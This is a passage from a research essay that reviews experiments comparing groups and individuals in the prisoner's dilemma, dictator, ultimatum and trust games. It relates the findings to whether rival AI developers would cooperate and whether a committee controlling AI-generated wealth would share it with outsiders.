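The better-reasoning account can explain why Kagel and McGee's teams overtook individuals in cooperation as they gained experience, which would be strange if groups were simply more fearful and greedy. Like greed, it also fits the larger gap between groups and individuals that Wildschut and colleagues found against opponents that always cooperate, since such opponents are safe to exploit. Fear, greed and loyalty probably shape what a group first wants to do, and reasoning probably matters more as the group learns what its choices lead to.

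This is encouraging for relations between rival AI developers, who can punish each other and may learn that cooperation benefits them. It is less encouraging for powerless outsiders, because even a controller that reasons well will have no selfish reason to share with people who can give it nothing in return.

### Loyalty or hostility?

A group that competes in the prisoner's dilemma raises its own payoff and lowers the other side's. It might compete because it cares about its members or because it wants the other side to lose. A loyal group might be generous to outsiders once its members had plenty, while a hostile group would not.

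Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, designed a game to separate the two. Two groups of three play, and each player starts with ten tokens. A player can keep a token, put it into a pool that helps their own group, or put it into a pool that helps their own group and also harms the other group:

| What the player does with a token | The player gets | Each teammate gets | Each member of the other group gets |
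|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmless pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmful pool | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A purely selfish player keeps every token, because a token is worth 2 to the player if kept and 1 if contributed. Contributing to either pool is a sacrifice for the group, since the player loses 1 and each of two teammates gains 1. Both pools have the same effect on the player and the teammates, so choosing the one that harms the other group shows either hostility or a wish to be ahead of it.

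If all six players keep their tokens, each earns 20. If they all use the harmless pool, each earns 30. If they all use the harmful pool, each gains 30 from their own group's contributions and loses 30 from the other group's, which leaves them with nothing.

Players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool. When members could talk before playing, they contributed more to their own group but did not harm the other group more. The researchers compared this with an older game that has only the harmful pool, where every contribution to one's own group hurts the other. People do contribute in that game, but they seem to do so mostly out of loyalty to their own group rather than aggression, since they have no harmless way to help it.

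Bauer and colleagues' experiment on nastiness supports the same conclusion for groups that talk. Students could pay a small sum to reduce a stranger's earnings, with no gain to themselves. Only 4% of students deciding alone did so, as did only 2% of groups that discussed the choice, but the share rose to 13% when members each chose in secret and the group hid their individual choices.

Halevy and colleagues' experiment is only partly reassuring. Players each decided for themselves what to do with their tokens, so it doesn't show what a group would choose together. The groups were also new, with no history of conflict. Insko's team had found, in its 2008 experiments with Chicken, that concern for relative standing made groups compete, though in that game a group could get ahead and earn more at the same time.

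Other researchers later tried the game with real groups, including football fans and supporters of political parties. Most players were still reluctant to harm the other side, except when moral conviction divided the two groups. They also tried a version in which players chose between helping only their own group and helping both. The more enmity there was between the groups, the more often players declined to help the other side. For outsiders who depend on an AI controller for a share of its wealth, being left out could do as much damage as open hostility.

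## When does the difference shrink or disappear?

In some games groups cooperate about as much as individuals do, and in one experiment they cooperated more. Researchers got these results by changing the payoffs, the length of the game, the players' certainty about the outcome, the two sides' history, or whom the decision-makers answered to.

### Milder conflicts

The standard payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 create a fairly severe conflict, but a prisoner's dilemma can be much milder. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3.9, 1 and 0.9 instead:

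| | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3.9, 1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from exploiting a cooperator | 1 | 0.1 |
| Loss from cooperating with a competitor | 1 | 0.1 |
| Loss to each side if both compete instead of cooperating | 1 | 2.9 |
| K | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 2.9 ÷ 3.1 = 0.94 |

Competing is still the dominant choice in the milder game, since it always earns a player 0.1 more. But if both sides compete, each ends up 2.9 worse off than if neither did.

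The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut described this difference in terms of noncorrespondence, the degree to which outcomes that are good for one side are bad for the other. Correlating the two sides' payoffs across the four possible outcomes gives a rough measure of it. A correlation of −1 would mean completely opposed interests, and +1 would mean identical ones. The correlation is −0.8 for the standard payoffs and −0.07 for the milder ones. When the highest and lowest payoffs add up to the same total as the middle two, as they do in both games, the correlation equals (K² − 1) ÷ (K² + 1). This correlation rises with K but stays below zero, because K is always less than 1 in a prisoner's dilemma.

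Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, varied noncorrespondence, the degree to which the two sides' interests conflict. Groups competed more often as it increased, but individuals did not. The change was larger for groups of women than for groups of men. The individuals' lack of response is a little surprising, since lone players in other experiments cooperate more when the conflict is milder (a higher K). But individuals in this line of research seldom compete in the first place, so they may have little room to cooperate more.

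A second team, Lodewijkx, Wildschut and colleagues (1999), got a similar result in *Competition between Individuals and Groups*. They had individuals and groups play against a cooperative opponent, with either low or high incentives to cooperate. Groups were more competitive than individuals only when the incentives were low.

Groups seem to behave much like individuals when the gains from cooperation are large enough. It is harder to say whether abundance from AI would make real conflicts this mild.

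### Games of shared interest

In their first experiment, Wolf and colleagues went beyond the prisoner's dilemma and tested three games in which the two sides' interests overlap more. One was Chicken. Another was Leader, in which the players are like two drivers who meet at a crossing. Each wants to go first but would rather go second than have both wait or both drive on. The third was Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers dancing and the other the cinema.

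In each game, a player can give way or insist. With the simplest payoffs for each game, which may differ from those in the experiment, the four games compare like this:

| Game | Both give way | One gives way, the other insists | Both insist | Correlation of payoffs | Were groups more competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 and 4 | 2 each | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 3 each | 2 and 4 | 1 each | 0.2 | Yes |
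| Leader | 2 each | 3 and 4 | 1 each | 0.8 | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1 each | 3 and 4 | 2 each | 0.8 | No |

In Leader and Battle of the Sexes, both individuals and groups took turns getting the better deal. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each side an average of 3.5 a round, more than any other fair arrangement would.

The players in these two games still saw themselves as two groups, so a sense of "us and them" does not make groups more competitive unless they can also gain something by competing.

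Part of that gain may be the satisfaction of finishing ahead. Wolf and colleagues found that concern for relative standing led groups to compete even when the two sides' interests largely overlapped, but only as long as competing didn't keep them from earning as much as possible. In Leader, for example, a group that insisted in every round might stay ahead of an opponent that gave way, but it would earn the worst payoff every time if the opponent insisted too.

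In the 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, participants also rated the reasons for their choice from 1 (not at all important) to 7 (very important). Group members rated the wish to earn more than the other person at about 2.9 on average, and individuals rated it at about 2.4. Both ratings are low, so few people admit to this motive, but it was one of the reasons on which groups and individuals differed significantly. They did not differ significantly on the wish to earn as much as possible for themselves.

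### When competing would ruin both sides

Chicken was the only game of overlapping interests in which groups still competed more than individuals. In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues tested two versions of Chicken with different payoffs for when both sides competed. When that payoff was very low, groups were no more competitive than individuals. The researchers compared this to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if an attack would destroy both.

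In Chicken, a worse outcome when both sides compete would restrain a player who is willing to exploit others. Suppose each side gets 3 if both give way and L if both compete. If only one side competes, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If the other side competes with probability p, competing earns more on average only when p is below 1 ÷ (3 − L). That limit is 50% when L is 1 but about 8% when L is −10, so even a 10% chance that the other side will compete would then make giving way the better choice on average.

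Groups show this restraint to avoid losses of their own. The same motive might restrain rivals in an AI race, but it would not protect outsiders from a controller that loses nothing by keeping everything.

### Expecting to meet again

Players may also hold back from competing if they expect to face the same opponent again. Suppose a game has payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and both sides cooperate until one competes, after which both always compete. If the probability of another round is always d, a side that keeps cooperating earns an average total of 3 ÷ (1 − d). A side that competes at once earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an average total of 4 + 2d ÷ (1 − d). Cooperating earns at least as much when d is 0.5 or more.

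*Interindividual–intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction* (Insko and Schopler, 2001) found that expecting future interaction made groups less competitive but made no difference to individuals. The effect appeared only in groups whose members trusted their opponents and scored high on "abstractness", a combination of two personality measures related to imagination and interest in ideas. Groups may therefore need some imagination to see the value of a future relationship, and some trust to act on it. However, because the effect held only for a subgroup, it is more likely to be a fluke than if it had held for all groups.

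An opponent's behaviour can make the future consequences of a choice more concrete. In tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous choice. Over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, always competing against tit-for-tat earns 4 + (9 × 2) = 22, while always cooperating earns 30. In *Long-term outcome maximization and the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1998) had participants play against opponents who were secretly working with the experimenters. The gap between groups and individuals shrank when these opponents played tit-for-tat.

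In *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences*, researchers prompted players more directly, by asking them to predict how their first choice would affect what the opponent did next. This reduced competition between groups. The researchers had criticised most earlier interventions as impractical outside the laboratory, but asking a board this question before it votes would at least be easy.

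Teams can learn the same lesson by playing. In Kagel and McGee's experiment, teams at first cooperated less than individuals but came to cooperate more as they gained experience, even though their games had a known last round. A known last round should make cooperation harder, because nobody can punish betrayal in it. A purely selfish player therefore betrays in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, a player does best by cooperating nine times and betraying only in the last round, which earns 31.

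In games with no fixed end, Cooper and Kagel also found that teams of two at first cooperated less than individuals, and the teams' discussions suggested that fear of being exploited was a major reason. In both settings, teams had to overcome their initial caution before they could do as well as individuals.

### Uncertain outcomes

In the games so far, each pair of choices leads to a fixed payoff. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared a game of this kind with one in which the outcome was partly a matter of luck. Their model was a security problem such as airline safety, where a company that pays for precautions reduces its own risk and, to a lesser extent, everyone else's. Two sides each decide whether to invest in precautions, and investing is the cooperative choice:

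| | Certain version | Uncertain version |
|---|---|---|
| **Both invest** | you lose 45 | you lose 45 |
| **Only you invest** | you lose 65 | you lose 45, with a 20% chance of losing 145 instead |
| **Only they invest** | you lose 40 | 40% chance of losing 100 |
| **Neither invests** | you lose 52 | 52% chance of losing 100 |

The average losses are the same in both versions. If only you invest, for example, you lose (0.8 × 45) + (0.2 × 145) = 65 on average. K is 7 ÷ 25 = 0.28, a severe conflict. Fear accounts for more than half of the distance between the best and worst payoffs (13 ÷ 25).

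The 202 participants, mostly students, played one version or the other, alone or in groups of three. They played ten rounds against one opponent, then ten against another, and so on for five to twelve opponents. The two sides never talked to each other. The cooperation rates were:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Certain version | 78% | 32% |
| Uncertain version | 22% | 52% |

With certain payoffs, groups cooperated far less than individuals. With uncertain payoffs, they cooperated far more. Both differences were statistically significant.

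Recordings of the groups' discussions suggest why they changed. When a member proposed not investing because it paid better, 13 of the 14 groups recorded in the certain version always agreed, but 11 of the 30 in the uncertain version refused at least once. Most of the refusals were about risk. Uncertainty also made the selfish strategy harder to spot. At least one member worked out that not investing always paid better in half of the recorded groups in the certain version, but in only 17% of groups in the uncertain version.

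These findings explain why groups might stop being more competitive than individuals, but not why they became more cooperative. Gong and colleagues suggest that members feared guilt and blame if their advice led to a large loss, and that they wanted to look nice to each other once it was unclear which choice was smart. They acknowledge that their data can neither confirm nor rule out these ideas.

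The reversal in the table calls for caution because it came more from individuals, whose cooperation fell by 56 points, than from groups, whose cooperation rose by 20. Investing was also the safer choice for the investor, so the groups may have been protecting themselves without caring about the other side. The samples were small, with 22 individuals and 16 groups in the certain version, and only about a fifth of the participants were paid based on how they played.

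The result is still encouraging for rival AI developers. Precautions against an accident protect the developer that takes them as well as everyone else, and a cautious committee might be more willing to pay for them than one bold person. Giving money away does not reduce the giver's risk in the same way, so the result is less relevant to sharing.

The certain version also casts doubt on the idea that experience closes the gap. Its groups had played a median of eight series of ten rounds, much more practice than groups get in most psychology experiments, yet they averaged only 32% cooperation. Kagel and McGee's teams did cooperate more with experience, but the two experiments differed in payoffs and team size, among other things, so practice may increase cooperation only in some games.

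### Earlier success together

So far the two sides have usually been strangers. In *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2019), some groups first played a coordination game, in which people do well by matching each other's choices, with members of the group they were about to face. Each pair of groups then played a prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperation was 42% after the coordination game and 8% without it.

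*Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier version of the paper by Cason, Lau and Mui, reports that letting the two groups communicate as well raised cooperation by 700%, from a baseline of 8.3% to about two-thirds of the groups.

A survey after the experiment and an analysis of the players' chats both showed that success in the first game made people care more about the other group. Even a moderate amount of care can change the game. Take the payoffs of 10, 9, 6 and 1, and suppose that a group values each unit the other side earns at half a unit of its own:

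| | They cooperate | They compete |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| **You compete** | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

Competing is no longer dominant, because you now prefer to cooperate if you expect the other side to cooperate, and you compete only if you expect them to. The prisoner's dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, in which the remaining obstacle to cooperation is fear that the other side will compete. In this game a group would prefer to return cooperation if it valued the other side's units at only an eighth of its own. With payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 1, where there is more to gain from exploitation, that weight would have to be four-fifths.

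The experiment shows that an experience shared by both groups can make them much more cooperative. It had no condition in which individuals played individuals, so it doesn't show whether the gap between groups and individuals closed. Unlike fear of retaliation, concern for the other side could also last after a controller no longer needed anyone's help. However, the researchers measured this concern soon after a shared success, in a game where the other group could still do harm through its choice.

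### Whom the decision-maker answers to

A group often leaves its choice to one person, whose behaviour depends on whether they must justify it to the rest. Pinter and colleagues found that leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than individuals. In a second experiment, guilt-prone leaders who were not accountable competed less than accountable leaders and did not differ significantly from individuals.

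Proneness to guilt is a personality trait that psychologists measure with questionnaires. One asks people to imagine, for example, that a co-worker is being blamed for a mistake they made themselves, and to rate how likely they would be to feel unhappy and want to put it right. The researchers' explanation is that a leader who doesn't answer to the group is free to follow ordinary norms of fairness, and guilt gives the leader a motive to do so. A single ruler who answers to nobody would have the same freedom, but might not be prone to guilt.

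The 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues shows how much accountability can matter. Each participant sat in a cubicle, talked to an opponent by video for one minute and then chose alone. Some believed they belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings, and others believed they were playing for themselves. Half expected to meet the two people on their own side afterwards to discuss their decisions, and the rest expected their decisions to stay private.

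When people expected the meeting, group members competed 50% of the time and individuals 14%. When decisions were private, the figures were 26% and 17%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So belonging to a group and sharing its money made little difference unless people also expected to meet the other members.

Participants in groups were more likely to believe that their own side wanted them to compete, whether or not their decisions were private. But this belief was associated with significantly more competition only among those who expected to explain their decisions. People seem to have done what they thought the group wanted mainly when the group would find out what they had done.

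The evidence has weaknesses. All the participants were women at one British university. The effect of accountability on the gap was only just significant (p = 0.041), and it missed the usual threshold in an alternative analysis (p = 0.085). The sample size is also inconsistent, since 236 participants make 118 pairs but the statistical tests imply 137. Still, the result agrees with several earlier experiments, including one by Pinter and colleagues, and with research in which negotiators who had to answer to their own side made fewer concessions and were less likely to reach agreement.

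Accountability to one's own side therefore has roughly the opposite effect to revealing members' votes to the other side, which made groups less competitive. The effect of accountability also seems to depend on what people think their side wants. Wildschut and colleagues cite a bargaining study in which accountability made negotiators with individualist values more competitive and those with collectivist values more cooperative. If directors believed their colleagues expected them to be generous, having to answer to them might lead the directors to share more.

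### Are groups exploiters or cautious reciprocators?

The psychologists Jaap Rabbie and Hein Lodewijkx concluded from results like these that groups are more sensitive to their situation than individuals are, and that they look competitive only because earlier researchers put them in situations that called for competition. Lodewijkx and colleagues called this "group adaptiveness" in their 1999 paper. They also suggested that much of the competition in earlier experiments began when one group broke its promise to cooperate and the other retaliated.

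A single broken promise can do lasting damage. Suppose both sides play tit-for-tat and one competes once by mistake. In the next round, the other copies that choice, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. If they are less forgiving than tit-for-tat, both may end up competing and earning 2.

Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser (2006), in *Better to be safe than to be sorry*, argued that cautious reciprocation can eliminate the gap. They drew on the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel's theory that people cooperate only if they both want mutual cooperation and expect the other side to cooperate. On this view, a group that competes may want to cooperate as much as an individual does, but need more evidence that the other side will too.

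Insko's team agreed that reciprocity helps, as their own 1998 experiment with tit-for-tat had shown, but they explained the result differently. Cooperation earns the most in the long run against tit-for-tat, so even a greedy group will cooperate once it understands this. We would expect the same result from either kind of group, so it can't settle the dispute.

An opponent that always cooperates is a better test, because a cautious reciprocator has no reason to compete against it. In their meta-analysis, Wildschut and colleagues found a larger gap between groups and individuals against such opponents, which counts against the cautious view. The 1999 experiment by Lodewijkx and colleagues also counts against it, because groups facing a cooperative opponent still competed more than individuals when there was little incentive to cooperate. Those groups seem to have been adapting to the chance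 of a profit. Groups also competed more when they could have withdrawn safely, which caution alone doesn't explain.

Rabbie and Lodewijkx still have a good case that groups are not competitive in every situation, and that broken promises make competition worse. The evidence supports them best when the other side can return a favour or punish a betrayal. Powerless outsiders can do neither, so even a policy of always repaying cooperation would give a controller no reason to share with them.

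## Do groups give less when the other side is powerless?

Economists have compared groups with individuals in the dictator game several times since 1997, with conflicting results. In this game, the recipient has to take whatever the other side gives. Groups gave much less than individuals in one experiment, about the same in two others, and very slightly more in the oldest.

### Teams of two

*A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game* (Cason and Mui, 1997) introduced the team version of the dictator game. Each student made one decision alone about $5 and one with a partner about $10, so $5 per person was at stake both times. The order of the two decisions varied but made no difference. Individuals gave away 26.1% of the money on average and teams 27.6%, or about $1.30 and $1.38 per person.

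The experiment tested two theories about group polarization, the tendency of groups to take a more extreme position after discussion than their members held before it. According to persuasive argument theory, discussion draws attention to good arguments for the view people already lean towards, which pushes them further that way. In social comparison theory, people want to look good to the group, so they move towards whatever they think it approves of. Cason and Mui found that the more generous partner tended to dominate the team's choice, and they thought this fitted social comparison theory better. That seems plausible, since it is awkward to tell a partner face to face that you would rather keep the money.

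The difference of eight cents in this experiment is weak evidence that teams are more generous than individuals, and it fits better with the two being about equally generous. Economists have often cited the experiment as the exception to a general finding that teams are more selfish.

### Teams of three

Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2007) tested whether the exception held in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*. They recruited 220 students at the University of Innsbruck and made half of them dictators, who received €5 in each of three rounds. In the first round, each dictator decided alone how much to give to one recipient.

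In the second round, 90 of the 110 dictators worked in teams of three. Each team had ten minutes in an anonymous chat to agree on a single gift that each member would make to one member of a team of recipients. The researchers had sorted the students by their first gift and put one student each from the least generous, middle and most generous thirds in every team. In the last round, everyone decided alone again. The other 20 dictators decided alone in all three rounds, so that the researchers could see whether repetition alone changed anything.

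| Average gift out of €5 | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who joined a team in the second round | €0.94 | €0.54 (as a team) | €0.66 |
| Students who always decided alone | €1.27 | €1.17 | €1.25 |

Students gave 19% of their money as individuals in the first round, and the same students gave 11% as teams. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If people controlling 100 units of wealth a year behaved like these students, one person in control would share 19 units and a committee would share 11.

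The comparison with the students who always decided alone is less clear. They gave more than twice as much as the teams in the second round, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). They had also given 33 cents more in the first round, though that difference could easily be chance. Between the two rounds, the teams' gifts fell by 40 cents and the lone students' by 10 cents, so the effect of deciding as a team was probably closer to 30 cents than to the second-round gap of 63 cents.

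Giving fell mostly because large gifts disappeared. The share of dictators who gave nothing rose only from 34% to 40%, but among those who gave something, the average gift fell from about €1.43 to €0.90. One student had given away all €5, while the most generous team gave €1.50 a head. The median student had given €0.50 in the first round, close to the teams' average of €0.54. Part of the gap may therefore exist because a few very generous people raise the average for individuals, and teams rarely follow their most generous member.

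That can't be the whole explanation, because the students were also less generous on their own afterwards. Those whose team had given less than they had given alone almost always gave less in the third round than in the first, while the others showed no systematic change. Deciding together seems to have made generous people more selfish without making selfish people more generous.

### What the teams talked about

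The chat records from Luhan and colleagues' experiment show how members argued for small gifts. In 22 of the 30 teams, somebody suggested keeping more "for ourselves", though nobody said outright that the team should be selfish. Members of 17 teams brought up fairness, but in 11 of those teams they used it as a reason to give less. They typically argued that the recipients couldn't expect a fair share because the recipients wouldn't have given one themselves.

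| Argument in the chat | Number of teams | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep more for ourselves | 22 | €0.51 |
| Fairness, as a reason to give less | 11 | €0.52 |
| Fairness, as a reason to give more | 6 | €0.70 |
| It is rational to give a certain amount | 4 | €0.25 |
| I know about economics, so give nothing | 2 | €0.00 |

There were too few teams to show that any argument changed the gift, but the chats help to separate the explanations for why groups compete. Fear and better reasoning are unlikely to have caused the gap, since the dictators faced no threat and had no problem to solve. The anonymity that a group gives its members probably didn't cause it either, because students who decided alone were just as anonymous to the recipients. That leaves loyalty to the team and members' readiness to help each other justify a selfish choice, and the chats contain many examples of both.

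The argument about what the recipients would have done is a kind of distrust that persists even when there is no danger. A company or state that won a race to build advanced AI could easily argue that its defeated rivals would have kept everything if they had won.

### Teams that gave the same as individuals

Two later experiments found no gap between groups and individuals. Franzen and Pointner (2014), in *Giving According to Preferences*, had students play the dictator game alone and then in random groups of three that discussed the decision by instant messaging. The groups' decisions did not differ from those made alone. In the groups, players proposed gifts in line with what they had given alone, and those proposals drove the final amount. The groups seem to have combined their members' wishes without changing them much.

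Dörrenberg and Feldhaus (2022), in *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?*, varied how deserving the recipient was. Groups and individuals again made similar decisions, however deserving the recipient was. People who had taken part in a group decision were more generous when they later decided alone, the opposite of the Innsbruck result.

*Contagion of Self-Interested Behavior*, a study of group dictator games in the *German Economic Review*, found a result closer to the Innsbruck one, with group decisions becoming more selfish when people played again with different group members. It also found that groups gave more to recipients at their own university than to recipients at another one, so some outsiders may fare better than others. A coalition of states, for example, might share with a culturally close neighbour and still give little to everyone else.

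### Why did the experiments disagree?

Luhan and colleagues discussed several differences between their experiment and Cason and Mui's. They thought the order of the decisions was unlikely to explain the different results, because Cason and Mui had tried both orders and got the same result. They also doubted that team size mattered. An earlier study had found no difference between groups of two and three in a prisoner's dilemma, and in other games teams of two, three and five had all been less altruistic than individuals.

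They considered two features of the older experiment more important. Cason and Mui called the members of each team to the front of the room, so everyone could see who they were, and then sent them into a hallway to talk. Earlier research had found that dictators give more when people can identify them, even if their decisions stay secret. Talking in person may also have made members more eager to seem kind. In Innsbruck, members didn't know who their teammates were and could propose giving nothing without anyone seeing their faces.

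Research on another game, the gift-exchange game, supports this explanation. An employer offers a wage, and a worker then chooses how much effort to make, which costs the worker something and benefits the employer. Luhan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kocher and Sutter found that teams acting as the employer made more selfish decisions when they voted electronically on proposals than when they talked face to face.

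But Franzen and Pointner's groups also had three members who communicated by text, and they gave as much as individuals. Text-based discussion may make selfish proposals easier, but it doesn't reliably make groups selfish.

Different norms among the participants could also explain the results. Both theories of polarization predict that teams will give less than individuals if small gifts are the norm, and more if large gifts are. Luhan and colleagues concluded from the chats that small gifts were the norm in their teams. But a researcher who infers the norm from what the teams said and did can explain either result afterwards, which makes the theories hard to refute. A better test would be to ask people what they consider a proper gift before any discussion.

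Chance may also explain part of the Innsbruck result, which rests on only 30 teams, because gifts vary a great deal from one person to the next. The experiments suggest that groups give about the same share as individuals or somewhat less, with estimates ranging from 1.5 percentage points more to 8 points less.

### Loyalty and the cost of giving

A simple calculation shows how loyalty can affect giving in the dictator game. Suppose a player values each euro a recipient gets at r euros of her own, and each euro a teammate keeps at t euros of her own. When she decides alone, giving one more euro is worth r − 1 to her, so she gives it only if r is greater than 1.

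In a team of three, raising the gift by €1 a head costs her and her two teammates €1 each and gives each of the three recipients €1. This is worth 3r − 2t − 1 to her. Raising the gift is less attractive to her in the team than when she decides alone exactly when she cares more about her teammates than about the recipients (t > r). If she cares about them equally, being in a team makes no difference. The same condition holds for a team of any size that faces an equal number of recipients.

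Students in an anonymous chat can't identify their teammates or the recipients, so they have little reason to care more about their teammates, which would explain why two experiments found no gap. Teams in Innsbruck often talked about "ourselves", though, which suggests that some teammates became loyal to each other anyway. Members of a board or a ruling party know each other and may have worked together for years, so t could be much larger for them than for students.

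In all these games a euro that the dictator gives up is worth exactly one euro to the recipient, so the experiments can't show whether groups would be more generous when giving does a great deal of good, as it could when a very rich controller gives to poor outsiders. Suppose each euro given is worth €8 to the recipients, and a player has r = 0.1 and t = 0.5, so she cares five times as much about teammates as about strangers:

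| | Each euro is worth €1 to recipients | Each euro is worth €8 to recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of giving €1 when alone | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Value to her of the team giving €1 a head | 0.3 − 1 − 1 = −1.7 | 2.4 − 1 − 1 = 0.4 |

When giving is worth €8, she would keep her money if she decided alone but would want her team to give, because the team's decision costs her the same amount and sends outsiders three times as much. Large enough benefits to outsiders can therefore outweigh loyalty to teammates. Real people don't weigh money this precisely, and some may refuse to sacrifice a teammate's money however much good it would do. But the calculation shows why a gap in giving found in the laboratory might not persist when the benefits are much larger.

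### Offering less when the other side can refuse

Outsiders who can still refuse a bad deal are in the position of the responder in an ultimatum game. According to Bornstein and Yaniv's *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* (1998), individuals typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, most often an even split, and responders reject a substantial share of positive offers. Luhan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that teams both make and accept smaller offers than individuals.

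Accepting a smaller offer is the better-reasoned choice for anyone who cares only about money, since refusing earns nothing. It also means that a small offer to a group carries less risk. In this example, with acceptance rates invented for the purpose, a proposer has €10 to divide:

| Offer | Chance that an individual accepts | Proposer's average earnings | Chance that a group accepts | Proposer's average earnings |
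|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 50% | €4.00 | 70% | €5.60 |
| €3 | 75% | €5.25 | 90% | €6.30 |
| €4 | 95% | €5.70 | 100% | €6.00 |
| €5 | 100% | €5.00 | 100% | €5.00 |

A purely selfish proposer would offer €4 to an individual and €3 to a group. So if groups offer other groups less than individuals offer other individuals, they may be doing so because they expect the other side to accept less. Low ultimatum offers are therefore weak evidence that groups are less generous.

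Comparing games in which the recipient can and can't refuse shows how much of an offer is strategic. Robert Forsythe and his colleagues made this comparison in 1994, reasoning that whatever people still give when the other side can't refuse must come from something other than fear of refusal. Luhan and colleagues cite a survey in which individuals gave 10% to 23% of the money in dictator games, where the recipient can't refuse. If individuals offer 40% to 50% when the recipient can refuse, a recipient without that power receives 17 to 40 percentage points less. This range is rough because the games came from different experiments with different participants. But even the low end is about twice the largest gap between groups and individuals in the dictator game. For outsiders, keeping some power to refuse could matter more than whether a person or a committee makes the offer.

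### Returning less when there is nothing to fear

The trust game separates caution from selfishness within one experiment. A group that sends little as the first player may only be afraid of losing its money, but the second player risks nothing and, as Luhan and colleagues point out, is basically a dictator. If the first player's €10 has become €30, returning €10 only repays the first player, returning €15 splits the money equally, and returning nothing has no consequences.

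The two main studies of groups in this game contradict each other on this point. According to Luhan and colleagues, James Cox's 2002 experiment found no difference in how much groups and individuals sent, but groups returned significantly less. A 2007 paper by Kugler, Bornstein, Kocher and Sutter, *Trust between individuals and groups: Groups are less trusting than individuals but just as trustworthy*, found that groups sent less than individuals but returned about as much.

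If Cox is right, groups are no more fearful than individuals but more willing to keep money that someone has trusted them with. If Kugler and her co-authors are right, groups are more cautious at the start but no greedier once they face no risk. The Innsbruck dictator results fit Cox better, and the two experiments that found no gap fit Kugler's 2007 trust study better.

This disagreement matters to anyone who backs an AI developer in return for a promise to share later. Cox's result suggests that a committee would be more likely than one person to break that promise. The 2007 study suggests that a committee would be about as likely as one person to keep it, though it might hesitate more before relying on others' promises. In either case, the backers may benefit because the second player, unlike the dictator in a pure dictator game, has received a favour first and may feel obliged to return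 it.

Gift-exchange games have a similar structure, because the worker chooses effort after the employer has committed to a wage. Kocher and Sutter found that teams in the worker's position chose lower effort than individuals. In *The aggregation of preferences in groups*, Brady and Wu (2010) compared individuals with groups that followed three different procedures for discussing and deciding. Groups behaved differently from individuals, but whether they were more or less generous, and by how much, depended on the procedure. They concluded that one cannot generalize about whether groups are kinder or more reciprocal than individuals.

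That conclusion may be a little too strong, since most experiments that find a gap find groups more selfish. But it explains why one well-run experiment can contradict another. Researchers who ask only whether groups are less generous may be averaging over arrangements that have opposite effects.

### Taking and destroying

A controller with secure control could take what outsiders already have, as well as keep its own wealth. Most dictator games don't allow taking. The Innsbruck teams, for example, could only give between €0 and €5. Of these teams, 40% gave €0, and some of them might have taken money if they could. The true gap between teams and individuals could therefore be larger or smaller than the one in the data.

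Allowing dictators to take seems to change their behaviour. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found no statistically significant effect of this option. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and found an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce Engel's work, quotes their conclusion that his results were robust with this one important exception. Conclusions about generosity from games that only allow giving may therefore not apply to a controller who can also confiscate.

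Destroying other people's earnings differs from giving less because it brings the destroyer no money. In the Slovak experiment by Bauer and colleagues, students did this more often when the group hid their individual choices, but not when they talked and decided together. Open discussion therefore seems to restrain pointless harm, even though it went along with smaller gifts in Innsbruck. Members may be ashamed to propose harming a stranger for no gain, but feel that keeping money for the team is loyal.

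So a powerful committee may be more likely to leave outsiders with little than to harm them out of spite. That would be little help to outsiders who depended on the committee for their income.

The table lists each comparison, with amounts where the game has a simple share to compare:

| Game and choice | Study | Who gave more, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, teams of two | Cason and Mui | Groups, by 1.5 points (27.6% against 26.1%) |
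| Dictator game, teams of three | Luhan and colleagues | Individuals, by 8 points (19% against 11%) |
| Dictator game, teams of three | Franzen and Pointner | No difference |
| Dictator game, recipients of varying deservingness | Dörrenberg and Feldhaus | No difference |
| Ultimatum game, offers | Bornstein and Yaniv | Individuals offered more, and groups also accepted less |
| Trust game, amount sent | Cox | No difference |
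| Trust game, amount sent | Kugler, Bornstein, Kocher and Sutter | Individuals sent more |
| Trust game, amount returned | Cox | Individuals returned significantly more |
| Trust game, amount returned | Kugler, Bornstein, Kocher and Sutter | No difference |
| Gift exchange, worker's effort | Kocher and Sutter | Individuals made more effort |
| Gift exchange, three group procedures | Brady and Wu | Direction and size depended on the procedure |
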